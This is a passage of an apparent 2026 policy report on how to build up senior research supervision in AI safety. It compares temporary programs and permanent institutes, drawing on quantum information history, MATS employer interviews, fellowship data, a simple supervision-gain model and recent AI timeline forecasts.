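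The second weakness is that nobody has to follow up on a program's questions. KITP's 2001 organisers described channel capacity and quantum complexity as largely unsolved, and both were on the 2009 list again. Hard problems can take decades, so this isn't evidence of neglect. But between 2001 and 2009 nobody was responsible for checking what had happened to the 2001 questions, or for noticing that chaos had dropped off the list and asking whether it should have.

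Some programs had follow-up work because somebody else paid for it. After the Newton program, the European collaboration gave participants a reason to keep meeting. After the 2014 program, Berkeley researchers had a five-year, $1.2 million NSF award, starting in September 2014, to study condensed matter physics from a computational point of view, according to Grantome. They probably applied before the program ended, so it may not have led to the award, but the money let people at the host's own university keep working on related questions. An isolated host would have no such researchers nearby to continue the work.

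A funder could make follow-up part of the grant by paying one organiser for a day a week over the next two years. The organiser would maintain the list of open problems, find out who is working on each and report at a reunion. At a full-time rate of $200,000 a year for salary and overheads, this would cost about $80,000, well under a tenth of the average cost of a Simons Institute program.

### Lock-in

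The corresponding risk for an institute is that its founders' opinions outlast the reasons for them. Preskill's views are a good place to look for this risk, since he has directed IQI and its successor from the start. In 1996 he wrote that he did not expect factoring to be among the most important long-run uses of quantum computers, and that he preferred Feynman's idea of using them to simulate quantum systems. Some people at the conference dismissed this as "the bias of a narrow-minded physicist". More than 25 years later he told Caltech that he expected quantum computers to help first with the study of materials and condensed matter, later with chemistry, and in the end with particle physics too.

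The founder may have been right all along, but when an institute has kept the same director and priorities for 25 years, outsiders can hardly tell whether he had good judgement or was just stubborn.

In 2011 Preskill and Kimble got the institute for both theory and experiment that they had asked for in 2000, so the move into experiments doesn't show that the institute could change direction. The interest in quantum gravity also suits Preskill, who had worked on black holes. IQI's founders kept to a good plan for eleven years, but we can't learn from their case what happens when the plan is bad. Institutes with bad plans have probably closed or attracted little attention.

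An institute is likely to be more locked in to a topic if it has bought expensive equipment for it. Suppose a university had founded a laboratory in summer 1999 around NMR, then one of only two technologies that could perform quantum operations. It would have bought magnets, hired NMR specialists and given some of them tenure, even though participants in Cambridge were already saying that NMR could not scale up. A theorist equally enthusiastic about NMR could have changed topic in a few months.

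Temporary programs have this problem too, because the same people often organise them. DiVincenzo helped introduce the 1996 proceedings, sat on the 1999 steering committee and coordinated KITP's programs in 2001 and 2009. Wojciech Zurek of Los Alamos was an organiser at the Newton Institute in 1999 and at KITP in 2001. This is natural in a small field, and it provides some of the continuity that programs otherwise lack. But a board that wants new ideas could require at least one organiser who has never run a program on the subject.

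Funders of a permanent institute can put outsiders on its hiring committees and limit the director's term. At each renewal, they can also ask which lines of research the institute has dropped since the last renewal, and why. If it has dropped none in ten years, either its founders chose unusually well or nobody there is able to challenge their choices.

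## The shortage of senior researchers in AI safety and what already exists

AI safety attracts newcomers much faster than it produces people who can supervise them. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reports that a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand did in 2025. It estimates that about 2,000 people will train as research fellows in 2026. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the number at 2,000 to 2,500. More people may therefore finish a fellowship in 2026 than worked in the whole field a year or two earlier, although anyone who takes two fellowships is counted twice.

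### What employers told MATS

The most direct evidence about supervisors comes from interviews with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at AI companies, think tanks, safety organisations, government bodies and foundations. MATS, a nonprofit that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for about three months, ran the interviews in the last quarter of 2025. John Teichman did all of them and wrote the report.

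He found that many organisations have the money to hire juniors but nobody to supervise them. A senior researcher can mentor only a few people well, so employers pick candidates who need almost no supervision, usually people with experience. Juniors who can't get a first job are then unlikely to become the supervisors the field needs.

Employers also want to have worked with a candidate, or to hear from a trusted colleague who has, because either tells them more than degrees, interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic references count for little, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". Some employers suggested that mentors fill in a standard evaluation of each fellow's speed, communication, independence and research taste, meaning the ability to spot promising directions and plan a project without constant guidance. Adopting such a form would take a program only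 an hour of each mentor's time.

Interviewees disagreed about how long a program should be. Three-month projects are often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision, so some employers wanted to watch candidates for longer. Others suggested four-week work trials, which would produce less research but let them screen four or five times as many people. The two groups may have different jobs to fill. Most technical employers currently want people who can run experiments quickly on an existing line of research, and four weeks may be enough to test for that, though it can't show whether someone would choose a good problem.

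Teichman describes the report as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, and doesn't state how many of the 23 people held each view. MATS chose the organisations itself and spoke to fewer people in policy than in technical research. It also benefits from the conclusion that fellowships are a crucial route into jobs. But MATS trains juniors and gains nothing by reporting that employers can't absorb them, so that main finding is more credible than the praise for fellowships.

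*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reaches the same conclusion about supervisors and cites supporting research by the training organisation BlueDot. But its author, who had been in the field for four months, warns that most of the review relies on MATS and its staff, so it adds little independent evidence.

### Whether the shortage lies elsewhere

MATS's records suggest that people willing to mentor part-time are not especially rare. MATS's *Summer 2022* lists seven mentors for the first full cohort. For the *Summer 2025* cohort, 115 people applied to be mentors and 57 took part. The *Summer 2026* cohort, the largest so far, was due to have 100 mentors.

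| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| Winter 2024 | 63 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

In four years, the number of fellows roughly quadrupled while the number of mentors grew fourteenfold. Some of the newer mentors may be fairly junior, and several may share a team of fellows. Mentoring is also a much smaller commitment than employing someone. Maksym Andriushchenko, a mentor based at a research institute in Tübingen, offers one to two hours of individual meetings a week, according to his MATS page. At the Alignment Research Center, a theory group in Berkeley, fellows get at least an hour a week and often two or three. Since its winter 2024 cohort, MATS has also paid research managers to check in with fellows every week and report to their mentors. The shortage is probably of people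 who can take responsibility for a junior colleague for years.

Some of these people could come from outside research. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* lists research managers among the hardest staff to find, but notes that a good one need not be a great researcher. An experienced manager from a biology institute or a software company might therefore take over much of a senior scientist's management work. Operations staff are scarce too, and a good head of operations might let an organisation take on several more researchers. 80,000 Hours describes a policy institute that received thousands of applications for a fellowship but only a few qualified applicants for the job of helping to run it.

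Other obstacles have little to do with how many senior researchers exist. Some large organisations told MATS that they had room to supervise more people but couldn't hire them because of internal rules on headcount. Nonprofits also can't match the millions of dollars that AI companies can offer, which explains part of the shortage outside the companies. A funder who closed some of the pay gap would mostly move senior researchers from one employer to another. This could still be worthwhile if the work outside the companies is more valuable, but it would add few supervisors to the field.

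Even money that donors have already set aside can be slow to arrive. Between 30 and 60 grantmakers worldwide distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year for AI safety. A former grantmaker cited in the forum review says that grantmaking teams are too busy to pursue some promising opportunities. The review also estimates that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, provides well over half of the philanthropic money.

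These complaints are consistent with employers' reports that they lack supervisors. But they also mean that a funder could sometimes get more supervision by paying for a manager, an operations chief or another grantmaker than by trying to train another senior researcher, which takes many years.

### Where the senior researchers are

Nobody seems to have published a census of senior AI safety researchers. MATS draws its mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, several nonprofits and a few universities, which gives a rough idea of where senior researchers work. Safety staff make up less than 5% of the workforce at each of the five large companies listed in Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025). But 2% of a 4,000-person company would be 80 people, which is a large group for this field.

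Senior researchers at AI companies can rarely spend a semester elsewhere. Universities expect their professors to take sabbaticals, but companies have no comparable custom, and a visiting researcher may reveal something useful to a competitor in casual conversation. Some of the work also has to happen inside the company. Putting a safety technique into a product means reducing harmful outputs without making the model worse at following instructions or writing code, and MATS reports that researchers can study this only at the companies that build the most advanced models.

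Smaller employers have a different reason for not letting their senior staff go on leave. If a nonprofit has only one person who can supervise its five juniors, all five lose their supervisor when that person goes away for a semester. The nonprofit might welcome the new ideas the supervisor brought back, but its juniors would probably get much less done in the meantime.

After winning the Fields Medal in July 2026, Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said he would join OpenAI to work on safety because the best place for him to do so was inside a machine learning lab (BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*). By September he was the scientific director of a new nonprofit, the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI). *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*, Jackson's interview for the Süddeutsche Zeitung, presents this as a choice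 he made instead of the OpenAI job. *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that he had taken leave from Toronto to work at OpenAI. In either case, despite his stated preference for a company, he was willing to lead an institute outside one when a funder provided $10 million.

Company researchers do make time for two-day workshops. The program committee for the *San Diego Alignment Workshop*, held on 1 and 2 December 2025, included people from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as universities. A Google DeepMind scientist served on the committee for the two-day *London Alignment Workshop* the following March.

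MATS avoids the problem of getting senior researchers to travel by having its fellows move to Berkeley or London, where many of the mentors already live. The mentors keep their jobs. At KITP, the senior researchers travel and the institute provides desks. The MATS approach gets far more busy people to take part, but they spend an hour or two a week on it and meet their own fellows more often than they meet each other.

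### Temporary programs

MATS is the largest of the fellowships with published numbers. It had 631 alumni when it invited applications for winter 2027, and it reports that 75% of those who graduated before 2026 work in AI safety or security. A few months earlier, it reported 80% for those who graduated before 2025. The drop may mean little, because the newer group includes people who had only just finished. Neither figure shows how many would have found such work without the fellowship.

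MATS's winter fellows will receive $6,400 a month for 12 weeks, along with housing, meals, travel and computing. Afterwards they can apply for a 6- to 12-month extension at $7,680 a month, which more than 80% of applicants get. The extension is like a short bridging post, though it may end before a fellow has finished one large project and chosen another. MATS also runs a residency for up to 30 people a year, with an incubation track for those ready to build a new research agenda or an organisation to pursue it.

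Iliad, an umbrella organisation for the mathematics of alignment, is closer to the Simons Institute's model. Its 2026 calendar had a five-day conference for 150 to 200 people in Berkeley, courses of three or four weeks, and a three-month fellowship in London. The fellows could drop in on the courses, which ran in the same building. According to its *Announcing* post, Iliad offers fellows $6,000 a month for travel and housing and selects applicants on estimated mathematical strength. PIBBSS's *Research Residency 2026* brought mathematicians to London for six weeks, in the hope that they would then raise money for new research groups or join other projects. Companies have also begun to run programs. OpenAI's safety fellowship for outside researchers lasts nearly five months, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Funds New AI Safety Program & Talent Pipeline*.

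| Program | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| PIBBSS residency, London | 5 January to 13 February 2026 | 6 weeks |
| STOC theory workshop, Salt Lake City | 22 to 24 June 2026 | 3 days |
| ILIAD conference, Berkeley | 3 to 7 August 2026 | 5 days |
| Iliad Intensive, Berkeley | 10 to 28 August 2026 | 3 weeks |
| Iliad Fellowship, London | 7 September to 4 December 2026 | 3 months |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 | nearly 5 months |
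| MATS autumn cohort | 28 September to 4 December 2026 | 10 weeks |
| MATS winter cohort | 19 January to 10 April 2027 | 12 weeks |
| MAISI research semester, Bay Area | from January 2027 | a semester |

Theoretical computer scientists have mostly met for only a few days at a time to discuss AI safety. In April 2025 the Simons Institute and IVADO, a Montreal research consortium, held a workshop on safety guarantees for language models. IVADO's *Safety-Guaranteed LLMs* lists Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Umesh Vazirani of Berkeley among the organisers. According to IVADO's *Ensuring the Future of Safe AI* (2025), it was the third major workshop of a semester on language models, so safety was one topic among several. The Simons Institute has also co-hosted a one-day meeting on AI policy (Funcheap's *AI Governance Workshop*).

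No semester on alignment has followed. The Simons Institute chose spectral theory and pseudorandomness for autumn 2026 and has announced a program on symmetry in computation for spring 2027 (Simons Institute, 2026). Anyone can propose a semester on alignment for autumn 2027 or later, but the proposal would compete with others from across theoretical computer science.

Some theorists are interested in AI safety. *The Role of Theory in Trustworthy & Interpretable AI*, a workshop at STOC, one of their main annual conferences, started from the complaint that generative AI had advanced largely without their ideas. Its organisers pointed to cryptography, learning theory and social choice (the study of how groups combine preferences) as sources of practical tools. In October 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute held a three-day conference in London, partly to bring in experts in complexity theory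 and other areas who had never worked on safety (Irving, 2025). The University of Sydney ran a six-week focus period that autumn, *Mathematical Science of AI Safety*, whose organisers said that many mathematicians want to help but can't see where to start.

In February 2025 the National Science Foundation also repeated its 1999 approach on a smaller scale, supporting a one-day workshop at the University of Pennsylvania. The workshop's report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), lists participants mostly from universities. A new institute opened eleven months after the 1999 quantum workshop, but nothing comparable has followed this one.

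Until 2026, nearly all the long programs were for people at the start of their careers, and established researchers met for a week or less. MAISI is the main exception. It plans to bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the Bay Area for a semester to learn from and work with people who build advanced models. It does not yet have much hosting capacity of its own, but it is also holding a winter school with the Alignment Research Center at an existing institute, SLMath in Berkeley. The school is about using a neural network's structure to predict its behavior without running many examples through it (SLMath's *Upcoming Scientific Events* (2026)).

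### Standing institutes and shared offices

Some of the field's standing institutes are university centres. Computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley in 2016. One of its researchers, Andrew Critch, founded MAISI with Tsimerman. A centre like this can supervise doctoral students for five years, and it also attracts outsiders for short visits. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, for example, spoke at a CHAI workshop in June 2025.

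Nonprofit institutes can hire faster than universities because they have no faculty to persuade. They include the Alignment Research Center and LawZero, which Bengio launched in Montreal in 2025. Temporary programs have helped create some of these institutes. Alumni of MATS have founded more than 30 organisations and research teams, including Apollo Research and Timaeus. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, said in a testimonial for MATS that his organisation "almost certainly would not have happened" without it. His statement is better evidence that MATS made a difference than a count of its alumni, but programs naturally choose the most favourable testimonials to publish.

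Governments run permanent institutes too. The UK AISI has its own researchers and funds outside researchers through its Alignment Project, which announced its first 60 grants and brought its total support to £27 million. A grant lets a professor start work on alignment without moving or spending a semester away, but it doesn't provide new colleagues.

Shared offices fall between a program and an institute. The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) and Constellation, in Berkeley, let people from several organisations work near each other for as long as their employers or grants allow. Iliad and PIBBSS both used LISA's offices in 2026, and most of the MATS fellows who won extensions after the winter 2024 cohort continued there. LISA therefore partly serves as a host institute for groups that recruit their own participants. If the evidence on proximity applies, people who work there all year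 should keep finding collaborators among the visitors.

MAISI combines features of a temporary program and a permanent institute. It has a scientific director and a fixed field, as a permanent institute does, but its first activity is a semester for visiting professors. Jackson reports that it is hiring dozens of theorists from mathematics, computer science and physics. It will work with OpenAI and other companies and is still looking for donors to add to Coefficient Giving's initial $10 million. That initial grant is twice the size of IQI's first grant, not adjusted for inflation, but Caltech was already paying IQI's professors.

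A research institute can close if its host university loses interest, as the Future of Humanity Institute did on 16 April 2024. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it at Oxford in 2005, and it did some of the earliest academic work on risks from advanced AI. The Faculty of Philosophy, to which it belonged, froze its fundraising and hiring in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. In its closing statement, the institute blamed growing administrative difficulties with the faculty. Anders Sandberg, one of its longest-serving researchers, wrote in its final report that it had also put too little effort into university politics to build a stable relationship with the faculty.

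These are mainly the institute's own explanations. If they are roughly right, the institute wasn't allowed to look for donors, so a shortage of donors isn't why it closed. IQI was safer because its professors' posts didn't depend on it. An institute staffed on fixed-term contracts inside a department it doesn't control has much less protection, and a large endowment wouldn't help if the department refused to let it hire.

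### What automated research may change

AI systems now do some of the work that juniors used to do, so the shortage may change within a few years. Some company teams told MATS that their work had "completely changed" in three years, with AI agents writing entire features. Experienced engineers gained the most from the agents because they could spot and fix poorly designed code. Junior engineers often accepted the code as it was, and someone later had to rewrite it.

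Over the next two to five years, the organisations expect to need fewer junior staff for technical tasks and more people with good judgement about what to work on. Most of the technical organisations also expect people who can create new lines of research to become more valuable within two years. A field with 2,000 new fellows a year may be training many of them for jobs that will soon be scarcer.

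Automation could relieve the shortage of supervisors if senior researchers can direct AI agents instead of human assistants. But somebody has to check the agents' work, which takes the same judgement as supervising a junior. Mathematicians already face this problem. In October 2026 the Simons Foundation, Anthropic and OpenAI committed $15 million in funding and resources to help them cope with AI, partly by examining results that AI systems had produced (NDTV's *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore To Help Mathematicians* (2026)). An experiment that seems to show a model is safe is much harder to verify than a mathematical proof, because a proof is either right or wrong and software can check some proofs line by line.

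The supply of future supervisors could also shrink. Researchers usually develop judgement by doing routine work and having someone explain their mistakes. If employers stop paying juniors for that work, they save money now but have fewer people to promote in five years. No single employer has much reason to prevent this, since a trained junior can leave for a competitor. Funders who want supervisors in the 2030s may have to pay for junior posts as training, even when an AI system could do the tasks for less.

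The evidence for this is still thin. The MATS interviewees described what they expected, and their most specific observations are about engineers writing product code. When a reader asked how well the 2024 edition's predictions had held up, a member of the MATS team replied that nobody had formally checked. Juniors who have used AI agents since their first year at university may also be better at spotting bad output than the juniors of 2025.

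Programs are adapting anyway by giving fellows more money for computing. Fellows in the autumn 2026 MATS cohort get up to $8,000 a month, and technical fellows in the next cohort can get up to $16,000, two and a half times their stipend. Much of this will pay for experiments on models, but some will presumably pay for AI assistants. Mentors' available hours have not doubled over the same period.

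### How AI safety differs from quantum information in 2000

Quantum information's senior researchers mostly worked at universities, so Caltech could open an institute with people it already employed, and KITP could fill a program with professors on leave. In AI safety, many of the people a program most needs work for companies, so a funder can't rely on universities to cover their salaries, and a semester program becomes more expensive. MAISI avoids some of this cost by inviting mathematics professors, but most will be new to safety and somebody will have to teach them the field.

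Company employment also makes open discussion harder. Many quantum researchers presented unpublished work at the Newton Institute, but a safety researcher on leave from a company may know the most relevant facts about an unreleased model and have signed an agreement not to discuss them. Company employment creates a conflict of interest too, because the field studies the products of its largest employers.

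AI safety also changes faster than quantum computing did. Preskill could plan for machines 20 or 30 years away, and a topic was usually still worth discussing two years after someone proposed it. Arb Research reports that AI teams say their work has changed completely in three years, and that leaders at some companies expect AI to do all AI research by 2028 or sooner. A program that takes two years to arrange could open with the wrong topic and the wrong participants. MAISI planned its first semester for January, about four months after it was announced in September 2026. KITP's rapid-response workshops would suit the field better than its ordinary programs, but they last three weeks at most. Permanent institutes have a similar problem, since a technique may become obsolete during a postdoc's three-year appointment to study it.

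The third difference, which may be the hardest for a funder to deal with, is that AI safety researchers don't agree on a number comparable to the error rate in quantum computing. In 1996, quantum physicists disagreed about whether a large quantum computer was possible, but they agreed that the answer depended largely on this rate, which experimenters could measure. In AI safety, Iliad selects for mathematical strength, while OpenAI's fellowship prioritizes empirically grounded work. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that some critics think the field has done more harm than good so far, for example by speeding up AI progress. Those critics might consider a program that doubled the number of researchers a failure.

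This disagreement affects who counts as senior. Employers trust references from researchers whose judgement they know, which works well among people who share an approach but less well for someone with a good idea from outside it. A host's board would have the same trouble ranking proposals from competing approaches. A primary aim of the Sydney organisers' six weeks was to set out some guiding questions for mathematicians. Quantum information already had such a list, Preskill's, before anyone founded an institute for it.

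## Choosing between them for AI safety: a worked comparison

An budget of $6 million would buy four semester programs on AI safety at the prices the Simons Foundation paid in its Berkeley institute's first decade. The same money would run an institute of IQI's size for a little over three years. Employers told MATS that they can afford junior staff but have nobody to supervise them, so it makes sense to compare the two options by how much supervision each would add to the field.

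Either form can add supervisors by bringing in people who are already senior in another subject, such as mathematics, or by keeping juniors in the field until they can direct research and supervise others. Both forms also take up supervisors' time at the start, because experienced safety researchers have to teach the newcomers, which leaves less time for their own juniors.

### A small model

One formula can hold all of this:

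Supervision gained = k[S(H − a) + G(H − b) − w]

*k* is the number of juniors a senior researcher supervises at a time. *S* is the number of senior researchers from other fields who join AI safety, and *G* is the number of juniors who become independent, both excluding anyone who would have done so anyway. The horizon, *H*, is the number of years after opening for which extra supervision is still useful. An outside senior needs *a* years (assumed to be 2) to learn the field before supervising anyone, and a junior needs *b* years (assumed to be 4). *w* is the number of years of senior researchers' time that the field gives up.

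The answer is in junior-years, where one junior-year is one junior supervised for one year. If H is shorter than a or b, the corresponding round bracket counts as zero because that person never gets to supervise, but the total can still be negative.

Over a six-year horizon, a mathematics professor who joins at the start supervises for four years, and a fellow who becomes independent supervises for two. One converted professor is therefore worth two successful fellows in years of supervision.

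| Input | Four programs | One institute | Two programs and bridging posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside seniors who attend | 40 | none | 20 |
| S, outside seniors who join | 40 × r | 1 | 4 (r = 20%) |
| G, juniors who become independent | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| w, senior-years given up | 10.7 | 2 | 5.3 |

These inputs are guesses, chosen to be plausible and easy to change. The share of outside senior researchers who join after a program is r. Each program also needs eight experienced safety researchers for four months, so four programs take 10.7 years of their time. An institute takes only two years, because the safety researchers it hires continue supervising there and lose time only to moving, recruiting and setting up.

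Over six years, the institute gains (1 × 4 + 5 × 2 − 2)k = 12k junior-years, or 36 if each senior supervises three juniors. Four programs with an r of 5% bring in two outside seniors and gain only (2 × 4 + 2 × 2 − 10.7)k = 1.3k. They match the institute if r is about 12%, which means nearly five of the forty outsiders change field.

Over four years, the institute produces no net gain. Its one outside recruit supervises for two years, which only replaces the two years the field gave up, and its junior researchers become independent as the period ends, too late to add to the total.

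### Adding bridging posts

A funder could also run two programs and spend the other $3 million on bridging posts for people who want to stay. At $250,000 a year per post, including overheads, that would fund four people for three years. If the offer of a post persuades four of the twenty outsiders to join, the design gains (4 × 4 + 1 × 2 − 5.3)k, or 12.7k, over a six-year horizon.

Given how rough the inputs are, that is a tie with the institute. If three outsiders join instead of four, the gain drops to 8.7k. The calculation also depends on everyone who joins staying until the horizon, although the posts end after three years. If two of the four leave at that point, the gain is 6.7k. The funder should therefore prefer outsiders who have a tenured job to return to, since they can keep working on safety when the post ends. The money could pay for someone to cover their teaching and for their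 first few students.

The ranking depends heavily on the horizon:

| Horizon (years) | Four programs, r = 5% | Four programs, r = 12% | One institute | Two programs and bridging posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10.7k | −10.7k | −2k | −5.3k |
| 4 | −6.7k | −1.1k | 0 | 2.7k |
| 6 | 1.3k | 12.5k | 12k | 12.7k |
| 8 | 9.3k | 26.1k | 24k | 22.7k |
| 13 | 29.3k | 60.1k | 54k | 47.7k |

Over periods shorter than about 3.3 years, every design in the table uses more of the field's supervision than it adds. From then until about 6.7 years, the mixed design adds more than the institute, because a converted professor starts supervising two years sooner than a junior does. Over longer periods, the institute's five juniors have time to catch up.

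The table favors the programs in one respect, because H runs from the opening and programs can take longer to open. If extra supervision will be useful for six years from the day the funder decides, an institute that opens after a year, roughly as IQI did, has five years left and gains 6k. Programs with KITP's two-year lead time have four years left and would need an r of about 21% to gain 6k. Running the four programs one per semester instead of all at once would lose about another 5k at an r of 12%, because the later recruits start later, but the funder could cancel the later programs if the early ones went badly.

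### Which guesses matter most

For the programs, the answer depends on r. With four programs and a six-year horizon, each extra percentage point of r adds 1.6k. Nobody seems to have published a value of r for any field. Oskar Painter, a Caltech experimentalist, moved into quantum computing, but cases like his don't show how many people heard the same discussions and didn't change their work.

The Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) could soon provide a first estimate of r, because it plans to host up to 30 mathematics professors from January 2027. If all 30 attend, one or two will join the field if r is 5%, and about six if it is 20%. The institute could also follow applicants who didn't get a place, or who accepted and then had to cancel, to see how many moved into safety without attending the semester.

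The institute's result depends mostly on G, which supplies ten of its fourteen senior-years. A G of five looks low given IQI's record. The NSF paid about $295,000 for each IQI postdoc who went on to a faculty post. At that price, before inflation, $6 million would place about twenty people, so a G of five counts only a quarter of them. Some discount is reasonable, because Caltech paid IQI's professors, AI researchers cost more, and many good postdocs would have found a post anyway.

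A faculty post is also an imperfect sign that someone can set a direction for others. A member of the MATS team has said that most safety organisations have one founder with a new agenda, and everybody else works on it. That suggests people who can set a direction are rare even among those who get jobs. The total at six years would rise from 12k to 22k if ten of the institute's juniors became independent because of it, and fall to 6k if only two did. MATS could narrow this range by asking its alumni, and applicants who narrowly missed a place, whether they now supervise anyone.

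The estimate of one outside recruit for the institute may be too low. According to the award summary on Grantome, IQI sponsored 120 visits by senior and postdoctoral scholars in roughly its first seven years, and 70 by graduate students from elsewhere. At that rate, an institute would receive about 50 senior and postdoctoral visits before the $6 million ran out. If one of those visits led a senior researcher from another subject to change fields, the institute's total would rise by 4k. Most of IQI's visitors probably worked on quantum information already, so an institute that wanted to recruit from other subjects would have to deliberately invite people who worked in them.

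Better figures for the remaining inputs would be easy to get. People who have moved into safety from another subject could say when they wrote their first safety paper and when they first supervised someone, and their answers would replace the guesses for a and b. Senior researchers' calendars would show how much supervision they give up during a program. In the model they stop supervising completely, although many would keep meeting their juniors by video.

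The number of juniors per senior, k, cancels out of the comparison if it is the same for every design. It may differ, because a professor new to safety may supervise fewer people well than a veteran can.

### How long supervision will be useful

Forecasters disagree about H by a factor of more than twenty. The shortest estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its AI 2027 scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast on 10 November that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows AI development much. They mean roughly that a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If human supervisors stopped mattering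 then, H would be about a year.

At the other extreme, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events. The median expert sees an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median year is 2047. Counting from 2026, H is 24 years using the experts' median date and 13 years using their earlier date.

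The forecasts differ partly because the groups are forecasting different milestones. The survey's definition requires a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical tasks of every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. A superhuman AI researcher only has to be good at AI research. Much of AI safety is AI research, so this narrower milestone is the better guide to when junior researchers will stop needing supervisors. Even then, people trained under supervision to check the automated researchers' results might be in great demand.

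But the groups also disagree about speed. The main reason for the November forecast was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, on how much AI is accelerating Anthropic's work. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues then extrapolated several trends, and most of their methods predicted that the superhuman researcher would arrive between February 2027 and mid-2028.

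That agreement is less impressive than it looks, because most of the methods rely on data about a single company. One uses Anthropic's own figures for the share of its research it has automated, and another uses self-reported productivity gains. Outsiders also can't check everything in METR's report. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might limit further acceleration, which is the part readers would most want to see before extrapolating.

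Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, gives one reason to expect a longer horizon. He had largely endorsed METR's findings but became less comfortable with that position. He argues that the findings concern only the automation of AI research, and that going from there to matching experts in every field may depend on data that AI companies can't easily collect. This is a good objection to forecasts of superintelligence, but it matters less here because a superhuman AI researcher would already change what junior safety researchers do.

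The other critic's evidence bears more directly on H. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google on real work inside the companies. He finds that the length of the research tasks OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than the AI 2027 scenario or extrapolations from METR's benchmark would predict. Benchmarks tend to use tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, and supervising research involves few of those.

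The long estimate has a worse problem, which is that the people who made it tend to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best system would manage tasks of 3.4 hours, at 80% reliability, on METR's benchmark. METR recorded 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

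The short forecasts have moved a lot within a year. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in one quarter. An automated coder is an AI that a company would keep even if it had to lay off all its software engineers to do so. In August the AI Futures Project reported only slightly shorter timelines, and Brendan Halstead, one of its forecasters, gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

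Three months later, the group said that even its most aggressive August model had assigned less than a 4% chance to the acceleration METR's report implied. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by Zvi, records that Eli Lifland's median forecast for the superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. A funder who had taken H from this group in August would have been planning a different institute by November.

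Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that or if it would fail if the crucial events came later. The model can quantify this advice.

Suppose H is either 1 or 13 years. The institute loses 2k in the short case and gains 54k in the long one, so it is worth starting unless the short case is more than 96% likely. This calculation overstates the case for the institute, because it treats a year of a senior researcher's time in 2027 as no more valuable than one in 2035. If only one year were left, a researcher's time in that year might be the most valuable the field ever had.

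Suppose a senior-year in the short case counts ten times as much. The institute is then worthwhile only if the short case is less than 73% likely. The limit is 47% for two programs with bridging posts and 22% for four programs with an r of 5%. The factor of ten is another guess, but any large factor favours designs that take little time from people already working on safety. A funder who half believes the November forecast should consider w first.

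### Three objections

Many of the people a program needs can't leave their companies or nonprofits for four months, which is a strong objection to full-time attendance. But MATS's mentors show that many of them can take part for a few hours a week close to home. If 32 safety researchers came to a nearby program for one day a week, w would fall from 10.7 to 2.1, and four programs would need an r of only about 6%, instead of 12%, to match the institute. Outsiders would meet fewer experienced people, so fewer might join, but part-time attendance would still be worthwhile as long as r fell by less than half.

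The program could also recruit its outsiders from universities, which would keep paying them. Theoretical computer scientists are promising candidates because some safety problems resemble ones they already study. STOC's *The Role of Theory in Trustworthy & Interpretable AI* (2026) covers such problems as how to trace a model's behaviour back to its training data, how to verify whether an AI system produced a piece of content, and how to align a system with the preferences of people who disagree. A cryptographer can start on the second problem without seeing any company's unreleased model. If such people needed one year to learn the field instead of two, four programs would match the institute with an r of about 9%, even with field seniors attending full-time.

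Theorists may not be the supervisors employers most want now, because they can't teach juniors to run experiments quickly. They would help more with creating new lines of research.

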